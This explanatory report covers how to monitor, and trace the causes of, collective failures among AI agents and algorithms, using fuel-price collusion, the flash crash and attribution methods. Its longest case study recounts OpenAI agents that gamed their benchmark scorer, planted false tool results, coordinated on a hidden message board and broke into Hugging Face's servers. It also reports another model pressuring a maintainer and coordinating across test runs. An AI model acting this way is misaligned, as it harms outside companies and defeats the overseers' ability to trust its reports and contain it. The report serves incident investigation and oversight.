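In Nagaraj and Lee's example, each agent causes an average harm of 0.15, independently of the others. A shared shock, which happens 3% of the time, adds 1 to every agent's harm, so the expected harm per agent is 0.18. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which here is the average harm per agent over the worst 5% of outcomes. In a large fleet, the independent harms average out to 0.15 per agent, and the shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst outcomes. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.15 + 0.03/0.05, or 0.75 per agent, and it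 stays there as the operator adds more agents. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that a single shock can hit the entire fleet. The numbers are illustrative, and the authors say that estimating them from real deployments remains an open problem. The argument therefore supports only the claim that more copies of a shared model won't help if that model can fail everywhere at once. Ecosystem audits could supply some of the missing evidence by measuring how often models fail together.

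Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that only measures taken in advance, such as reducing dependence on one model, can remove this risk, not monitoring. Their conclusion applies to irreversible harm, which they assume no review can intercept. Monitoring still helps when harm can be undone, such as when an operator can reverse a bad payment.

### Interactions and updates that an audit misses

An audit on fixed cases can find correlated failure and dependence, which are conditions for collective failure, but it can't observe feedback between agents. No system receives another's response, so effects can't build up between them. The two booksellers' programs would have passed such an audit. A map of shared components wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the programs had different owners and different rules.

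Nagaraj and Lee show how agents that share no model could still cause harm at the same time. In one version of their example, there is no shared shock, but each agent's harm increases by a fraction of the average harm the others cause. The fraction is 10% in normal conditions and 60% under stress, which happens 3% of the time. The expected harm is about 0.17, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.29. An audit that tested these agents separately in normal conditions could find no correlation.

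The assumption that agents defer to one another more under stress is untested. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models traded on private signals while seeing what others had done. The models followed their own signals 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. This suggests that models may be less inclined than professionals to copy others in ordinary conditions, but nobody has yet run the experiment under stress. An auditor could check the assumption by measuring each agent's response function with and without a tight deadline.

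An audit also goes out of date quickly. If an ecosystem has 12 systems and each is updated every 90 days on average, one of them changes about once a week. The auditor can rerun the same cases automatically after each update, but developers may end up training on reused cases. The failure rate would then fall without any improvement for real users. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a pattern consistent with such leakage for some of its forecasting questions. An auditor should therefore keep some cases unpublished and replace them regularly. A fall in joint failures should count as real only if it also appears on cases the systems have never seen.

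## Monitoring aggregate outcomes

Tests on fixed cases can't show how deployed agents affect one another, but the effects may appear in figures that somebody already collects, such as prices or waiting times. An investigator can monitor these figures without a theory of how the agents might fail. Anyone charting the price of the book *The Making of a Fly* would have noticed a problem within days, even without knowing that two programs were setting it, but the chart wouldn't have shown which program to change.

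### Choosing an indicator and an alarm

An indicator should measure the harm and as little else as possible. Fuel prices, for example, follow the price of oil, so a regulator who suspects that pricing software is weakening competition should track the margin, which is a station's price before tax minus the wholesale price. The indicator should also cover the group of agents that affect one another. Fuel stations compete with others nearby, so the regulator should measure margins in each local market.

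The baseline is the indicator's normal level and variation before the agents were deployed. It should cover at least a year if the indicator varies by season. Ideally, the investigator also tracks places that don't adopt AI, to separate AI's effect from changes that happen everywhere.

A simple alarm goes off when the indicator is three standard deviations above its baseline average. This catches sudden jumps but is slow to catch a small, lasting rise. If the average rises by one standard deviation, an observation crosses the limit only about once in 44 periods. A cumulative sum is faster:

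S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

Here z_t is the latest observation's distance above the baseline average, in standard deviations, and the alarm goes off when the sum S exceeds 5. In normal conditions z averages 0, so subtracting 0.5 each period pulls the sum back towards zero. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum gains about half a point per period and sets off the alarm in about ten periods. Each of the two alarms goes off by mistake less than once in 700 periods on average, provided the observations are independent and follow a bell curve.

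The investigator should decide in advance what response each alarm triggers, who must act and by when. Otherwise, people who profit from the agents can argue after every alarm that this rise is an exception. Since an alarm doesn't identify the cause, the first response should be easy to carry out, reversible and useful for finding the cause. A fuel regulator might ask every station in the affected area which software it uses, and suspend the software only if margins stay high and the answers suggest it is responsible.

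### German fuel stations

In 2017, German trade publications reported that AI pricing software had become widely available to fuel stations, but no public record showed which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from the stations' prices. They could do this because German stations have had to report every price change since 2013, under a scheme meant to help drivers find cheap fuel.

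In a draft of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible break and kept the week with the strongest evidence that behaviour differed before and after it. Stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in reaction time went from reacting in 64 minutes to 54.

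One break in a station's habits is weak evidence that it adopted the software, since 13,133 of the 16,027 stations had at least one. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if two habits changed within four weeks of each other, and 3,323 stations met this test. More than half of these changed in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software reportedly became available. For the accepted version, they used four markers, including reactions to oil prices and the weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters, according to a summary by co-authors Clark and Ershov (2023).

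A plain regression showed a negligible effect, but stations that adopt may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used an instrument, which is something that influences adoption and should affect a station's margin only through adoption. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. When this share was ten percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to have adopted.

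The draft gives these changes in average margin, from a starting level of about 8.3 cents per litre:

| Stations | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| No competitor in the postcode | +0.3 cents (not statistically significant) |
| At least one competitor in the postcode | +0.9 cents |
| Two-station markets where one adopted | −0.8 cents (not statistically significant) |
| Two-station markets where both adopted | +3.2 cents |

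In the accepted version, Clark and Ershov report an average increase of roughly 15% for adopters, and almost 40% in two- or three-station markets where every station adopted.

### Why both stations had to adopt

A likely explanation is that fast reactions make price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €10. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 150 litres, earning €12 an hour until its rival matches the cut. Both then earn €8 an hour for the hour it takes prices to recover. If the rival needs 64 minutes to react, the station that cut its price gains €2.13 and then loses €2.00. If the rival reacts in five minutes, that station gains only 17 cents before losing €2.00. When only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting its slower rival, so competition continues.

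The price records fit this explanation. Where both stations had adopted, each became 18 percentage points more likely to respond to the other's price cut within five minutes, but responses to price increases did not change similarly. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more undercut the cheaper one on about 10% of days. This almost stopped once both had adopted.

### What the fuel study proves about collusion

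The study provides fairly good evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors, and they did not. Margins at those stations should also have risen if a brand had raised its prices nationwide when it bought the software, a possibility that would otherwise be a serious objection to the instrument.

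The size of the effect is much less certain. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, and within the draft's margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. Hammond and colleagues quote a 28% increase for such markets, compared with 38% in the draft. Most of the increase also came more than a year after both stations had adopted, and the data end in December 2018, so this part of the estimate depends on a short period.

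It is even harder to establish whether the programs learned to collude. Assad and colleagues argue that if the programs had simply failed to learn to compete, margins would have been high from the start and perhaps fallen later. Margins instead rose slowly, which fits simulations in which pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that the rise took a couple of years, about as long as collusion between people took in an earlier study. It adds that discrepancies in the research may cast doubt on the field evidence.

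The researchers did not observe the software itself. One vendor named in the trade press, a2i, told them that it had never been active in Germany. They don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same program, and say they have no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of pricing software, which would show whether the effect depends on rivals sharing a program. They also note that adopting such software independently would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if it raised prices.

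Lee calls the field evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "now substantial", but the studies don't all find the same pattern. Brown and MacKay found that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all sellers. Assad and colleagues looked for this effect among German fuel stations and found no significant change at stations whose rival had adopted. A regulator who watched only for the pattern found in Germany could miss a similar harm elsewhere.

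A national average would have missed the German pattern too. If 200 stations raise their margins by 3.2 cents, the average over 16,027 stations rises by 0.04 cents. To detect the pattern, a regulator would have had to watch small local markets separately, which requires many more indicators and so produces many more false alarms.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The fall was obvious without a statistical test. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price soon began to recover. The exchange had set the trigger in advance, so nobody had to work out why prices were falling before trading could be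 paused.

Finding the cause took much longer. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, released preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). The final report focused on a program that sold 75,000 futures contracts for a mutual fund company. Its rule, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Under this rule, the program would sell faster when trading got busier, even if the extra trading was only other programs passing the same contracts back and forth. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading, its sales would keep growing.

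The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) criticized the report on the crash for offering few convincing explanations. In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that contributed to the conditions behind the crash. A whistle-blower had uncovered his alleged role, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 2016, Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

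### Signals before a sudden shift

An alarm would be more useful if it went off before the damage. Some populations recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they move to a different state. A simple model describes this:

x_{t+1} = φ·x_t + noise

Here x_t is the indicator's distance from its usual level, and the autocorrelation φ is the share of that distance that remains one period later. If the noise has variance σ², the indicator's variance is σ²/(1 − φ²). Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases this variance from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ² and lengthens the time a disturbance takes to halve from one period to nearly seven.

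The opinion groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied show why φ should rise as a group nears the boundary of the trapped region. If all the agents in a large group answer at once, φ is the slope of their response curve at the point where the group has settled, and this slope reaches 1 at the boundary. With conformity β = 2, φ is about 0.48 when the bias h is 0.2, 0.71 when h is 0.25, and 0.91 when h is 0.265, just short of the boundary.

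The investigator removes trends and seasonal patterns from the data, then estimates φ and the variance over a moving window. Short windows give poor estimates. With 50 observations per window and a true φ of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.12, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between two windows could easily be due to chance.

These signals have a poor record. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) tested them on 126 long records of marine and freshwater species. Of the 170 cases with a rise in variance, a turning point in a species' numbers, or both, only 9% had both. In 53% the variance rose without a turning point, and in 38% there was a turning point without a rise in variance. When they used autocorrelation instead of variance, 13% of cases had both. Results from stock markets are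 mixed. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that variance rose before major crashes but that recovery didn't slow.

These signals can't warn of a shift caused by a sudden push, such as a huge sell order or an overnight model update. They can also be falsely reassuring. In the stock-market model by Meng and Chen, low everyday volatility can coexist with a high risk of extreme losses, so a regulator who treated calm prices as a sign of safety could miss that risk.

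### How often an alarm is right

Most of a good monitor's alarms are false if real shifts are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of real shifts, raises an alarm in 5% of the periods without one, and a real shift happens in one of every 100 periods. Over 10,000 periods, it catches 90 of the 100 real shifts and raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 periods. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true.

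An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the probability of a real shift from 1% to 15%. A 15% probability justifies asking stations about their software, but probably doesn't justify banning it.

Requiring two indicators to agree helps a lot if their errors are independent. With two such alarms, 81 of the 100 real shifts set off both, but only about 25 of the other 9,900 periods do, so 77% of the joint alarms are true. Assad and colleagues applied the same principle by requiring two habits to change within four weeks. The benefit shrinks if one disturbance can set off both alarms, as a change in oil prices might. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar limit for monitoring AI agents, in which part of the risk of missing a failure can't be diversified away.

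### Slow changes in society

Some harms might build up over decades without a tipping point. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over work that all three now need people to do. This could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The paper proposes indicators such as AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the complexity of legislation.

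Indicators such as AI's share of GDP track how much AI does, but they don't directly measure how much control people have lost. A company might let AI make most of its decisions while its managers can still reverse any of them. More direct measures would be how often people overrule an AI system, whether their decisions then take effect, and how long the organisation could run without the system. AI's share of GDP is also hard to define. If a lawyer drafts a contract with an AI model, no accounting rule determines how much of the fee to attribute to the model.

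Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes a study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in which AI agents assess people for social services, and their separate assessments build up into lasting scores. The study describes patterns of risk but doesn't provide indicators for them. An authority could measure this pattern by tracking how long an unfavourable assessment keeps affecting a person's later applications.

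Developers publish some usage data. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, sorts samples of Claude conversations by work task and by how far users delegate the task. In its September 2025 report, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. This could mean that people trust AI with more work, or it could reflect new features or a different mix of users. The data cover only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic decides what to measure and publish.

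### What financial authorities watch

Meng and Chen note that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund are all concerned that AI systems are becoming more similar. In its October 2025 report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, discussed indicators such as dependence on a few AI suppliers. It described monitoring as still at an early stage, held back by data gaps and a lack of common definitions.

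Indicators such as the share of banks that depend on one supplier mostly measure exposure. If that share is 80%, many banks could fail together, but the figure doesn't show whether their AI agents are already pushing one another towards the same trades. Authorities would also need to measure outcomes, such as how similar investors' holdings are and whether their returns move together in a crisis.

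Meng and Chen show how hard it is to monitor aggregate outcomes with public data. They used 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 US investment managers between 2013 and 2024, and treated growing similarity as a sign of AI adoption. But index funds also make holdings more similar. Another of their measures, the number of AI-related disclosures in company filings, grew more than fiftyfold, perhaps partly because the subject became fashionable. Quarterly holdings would also contain almost no trace of a crash that lasted a few minutes.

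### Missing baselines and missing harms

Monitoring often begins after the agents are already in use. The German researchers were lucky to have a detailed price register from before 2017, and even they couldn't identify stations that had adopted before their data began in January 2016. Such stations count as non-adopters, which makes the estimated effect too small if their margins had already risen. An investigator without a baseline can look for records kept for another purpose, such as tax returns, or compare places that adopted at different times. If neither is possible, swapping models in some places may be the only way to measure the effect.

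Some harms don't appear in any statistic. If agents that screen research proposals all favour similar ideas, the number of funded projects stays the same, and nobody can count the discoveries that the rejected projects would have led to. An average can also hide who is harmed. In the German draft, the highest prices fell at adopting stations without local competitors while margins rose at stations with competitors, so some drivers may have gained from the software while others paid more. Regular interviews with the people affected, and a way for them to report problems, can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure.

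### When agents change the numbers

An indicator becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to control it. Suppose a regulator investigates every station that matches a rival's price cut within five minutes. Software that waits six minutes would escape the alarm and still make price cuts unprofitable. If investigations cost the station money, software that learns from profit could discover this evasion without anyone programming it. The regulator should therefore base the alarm on the harm itself, in this case the margin, and keep some supporting indicators secret.

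Agents can also distort statistics without intending to. In the flash crash, the selling program used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb, but other programs were inflating that volume by trading rapidly with one another. The order book was also misleading. According to the news report on the charges against Sarao, he was spoofing (placing orders he planned to cancel), and his orders made up 20–29% of the book's sell side.

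Language-model agents can influence many more kinds of data, since they can answer surveys, post reviews, and write the reports that managers use to calculate performance. The agents in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident tampered with the program that scored them, which shows the risk of relying on any figure that the monitored agents can edit. An operator should store the raw records where the agents can't write to them and check the totals against something outside the agents' control. A fuel regulator, for example, could compare reported sales with deliveries to the stations' tanks.

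## Tracing an observed collective failure to its cause

After an alarm or an incident, an operator knows that something went wrong but not which agent, message or rule to change. Investigators can work back to the cause in four steps:

1. Preserve the joint record. Before anyone restarts the system, copy every agent's transcript, everything the agents shared, and the exact prompts and model versions.
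2. Rebuild the order of events across all the agents.
3. Rerun the group from a saved state with one agent, message or channel removed.
4. Run the same agents apart on the same work, to find out whether they would have failed anyway.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how hard these steps can be. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

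OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the targets. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led some to set up or find the message board hidden in a shared store of software packages. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used this unsanctioned board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 joined the attack. Most of them were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. About 95% ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

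### Putting the record back together

OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent. Investigators can run this check whenever they have two overlapping records.

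The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions. METR therefore found moments when an agent saw the real time, such as in a web server's reply, and interpolated between them. To test this, METR hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This is accurate enough to order events that are hours apart, but not to tell which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

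Some evidence had already been lost when OpenAI switched to a fresh package store on 6 July, two days before the main board began, and wiped an earlier board. Resets of the agents' containers also erased records of some of their activity. At least 96 transcripts contain false tool results that agents planted while testing ways to fool the scorer. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

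After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, so METR couldn't query it. That made sense as containment, but it ruled out rerunning about 95% of the attackers. An operator should preserve both the logs and a way to run the model in isolation.

METR also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run some of the attackers. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

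### Did the group make its members worse?

The group may have made its members behave worse, or agents that were already misbehaving may have found one another. Much of the evidence fits both explanations.

As Anderson suspected, the cheating clearly began before contact. Agents also had the idea of a board more than once: a different one was active about five hours before the main one, whose founder didn't know about it. METR had its analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, but only 21 in helping their peers. (METR didn't check these labels closely.)

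Other evidence suggests that the group mattered a lot. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share rose above 90% afterward. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

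The group also helped a mistake persist. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret text that proves a successful break-in. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would check how they obtained the text, so they didn't simply submit it. OpenAI had not implemented that check. Agents passed the false belief on to newcomers along with their research notes. Without that belief, most agents would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

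The 90% figure can't settle the question, because every agent on the board had access to both its peers' encouragement and their method of attack. METR's broader set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so it contains no comparison group. The obvious comparison group would be agents that faced impossible tasks and never found the board. If hardly any of them tried to break into an outside company, that would show that contact with the board made a difference, but not whether it made agents more willing to attack or only more able to.

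An experiment could test whether a group makes its members more willing to attack or mainly more able to. A tester would give single agents an impossible task in a closed sandbox with an imitation of Hugging Face. Some agents would find working credentials and a method of attack in an ordinary file, and others would find the same information in messages from peers who were already attacking. If 85% of the agents with the file and 90% of those with the messages attacked, that would suggest that the group mainly supplied the means. If the rates were 10% and 90%, that would show that the group changed what its members were willing to do. A third set of agents, with neither the information nor the peers, would show how often an agent attacks without help.

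Until somebody runs such a test, the best-supported account is that the agents already tended to cheat, and working as a group let them carry out an attack that few of them could have carried out alone. One agent asked the board for credentials, another found them and discovered how to read private files, and a third ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It is still unclear how much the group weakened its members' restraint.

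Investigators can sometimes tell from the record whether an agent copied a behavior or invented it independently. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used the mailbox. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. In the next clear case, an agent inspected somebody else's mailbox and then wrote that it would adopt the new convention. Investigators could likewise check what each attacker had read before it joined the attack.

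Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had ranked as the main coordinators. METR couldn't determine why they stopped. The attack then wound down, but the decline can't be attributed to the coordinators' absence, because hundreds of followers may have stopped too and the attack had produced little of use to the agents.

### Training and the UK runs

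A habit that all the agents learned in training could also explain why so many joined. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training, in which agents learn to work under a coordinating agent, played an important role in making them defer to others. Each agent would have this habit but show it only when others gave it work. OpenAI could test this by running versions of the model from before and after that training in the same scenario.

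METR's investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's proposed questions include whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would fix it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Findings that the UK AI Security Institute announced on 4 August make an explanation specific to OpenAI less likely. According to Anderson, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a real attack during cybersecurity testing by pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project. Instances of the model coordinated across test runs, as mentioned earlier, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Testers should therefore remove whatever one run leaves on public sites before starting the next. The runs don't help much in deciding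 between the two explanations, though, because Anderson thinks these agents, too, may have been misbehaving before they found one another, and he doesn't say how many runs there were.

### Dividing a loss among agents

Once investigators can rerun a group of agents, they can estimate how much each one contributed to the failure. Suppose agent A approves a false invoice for $600 and agent B pays it without checking. The company loses money only if both agents take part.

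Leave-one-out attribution removes one agent and measures how much the loss falls. Removing either A or B prevents the whole $600 loss, so each agent is blamed for all of it and the scores add up to $1,200. Each score is correct, but they don't divide the loss between the agents.

The Shapley value does divide it. It is an agent's average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join:

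φ_i = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, v(S) is the loss when only the agents in set S are present, and the sum runs over every set that doesn't include agent i. The loss appears when the second agent joins. A and B are each second in one of the two possible orders, so each agent's share of the loss is $300.

If we add agent C, a backup that pays any approved invoice B has missed, the three agents can join in six orders. A completes the loss in the four orders where B or C is already present, and B and C each complete it in one.

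| Method | A (approves) | B (pays) | C (backup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, without C | $600 | $600 | – |
| Shapley, without C | $300 | $300 | – |
| Leave-one-out, with C | $600 | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley, with C | $400 | $100 | $100 |

Leave-one-out now identifies neither of the agents that pay invoices as a cause, because when one is removed, the other still pays them. The same would probably happen with the attack on Hugging Face, because many of the roughly 700 attackers did similar work, and removing almost any one of them would have changed little.

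Investigators can also keep an agent's role and replace its model, but the scores then depend on the substitute. Suppose one substitute catches the false invoice 20% of the time in A's role, approving invoices, and 90% of the time in B's role, paying them. Replacing A's model saves $120 on average and replacing B's saves $540, so B looks like the bigger problem. A substitute with the opposite strengths would reverse the ranking.

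### How well attribution works on real agents

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) compared these methods on teams of four to six agents. Leave-one-out and Shapley usually ranked the agents similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82. Leave-one-out used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens as methods that test many combinations. On a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50, as the invoice example would suggest.

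Removing an agent also tends to single out coordinators, since a team may stop working without one even if the coordinator didn't cause the failure. Replacing the agent's model keeps the coordinator's role in place, and it spread the scores more evenly in teams that had a coordinator. Lu and colleagues note that these scores depend on the substitute, and found that larger substitutes didn't consistently improve the team's results.

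The ranking also depends on the outcome measure. In a team of medical agents, replacing the model behind the specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score more than any other replacement. The agents ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two measures, although some of the differences were only about one percentage point.

Asking a model to predict what would happen without one member of the team is a poor substitute for rerunning the task without that member. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, such predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. More capable models weren't consistently more accurate.

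*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) assigns a Shapley value to each action instead of each agent. Four agents acting over five steps produce 20 actions, which have about a million possible subsets, so the paper estimates the values from random samples. With 1,000 samples, the estimates were nearly proportional to the exact values.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to crises in three kinds of simulation. In a social network, most of the risk built up almost immediately before the event. In an economy, most of it had built up long before the crisis, with 46–79% of the run still to go on average, depending on the model. An investigator who saves only the last day of logs could therefore miss the cause of a slow failure. They also conclude that a few agents usually drive such events and that these agents often behave erratically.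 The link with erratic behaviour was strong in the economy but absent in the social network with GPT-4o, where the correlation was −0.13.

Their method can assign blame wrongly when interaction causes the failure. It replaces the removed actions with safe ones chosen by experts and replays all the other actions as recorded, so the other agents can't react to the change. If A's message persuaded B to attack, deleting the message while replaying the attack leaves the harm in place, and B gets all the blame. If the agents are instead rerun live without the message, B can decide again whether to attack.

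### Incidents that leave too little evidence

Live reruns diverge by chance even when nothing changes, so a single rerun that avoids the failure without the suspect agent is weak evidence that the agent caused it. Investigators need about 300 runs with the agent and 300 without it to reliably detect a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 20%. That many runs is impractical when 1,200 agents work for days, but if the model is still available, investigators can rerun one agent's decision from just before it joined the attack, with and without a particular message.

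Investigators also see only the incidents that somebody noticed. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned boards since May, but the security investigation in early July began only after their heavy traffic caused an outage. A quieter board might have gone unnoticed. Investigators can't learn how often such boards lead to attacks by studying only the one that did, so they should also search old logs for boards that didn't and compare them.

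Finally, no single company holds the whole record. In this case, OpenAI had the transcripts and Hugging Face had its own server records, but agents also worked from another company's customer account and passed some files through outside services. METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details and didn't check the report OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it noted any important removals. Companies whose agents interact could agree in advance to synchronise their clocks, label each agent consistently and give their logs to a neutral investigator after an incident. Without shared labels, an investigator may not be able to tell whether suspicious accounts at two companies belong to the same agent.
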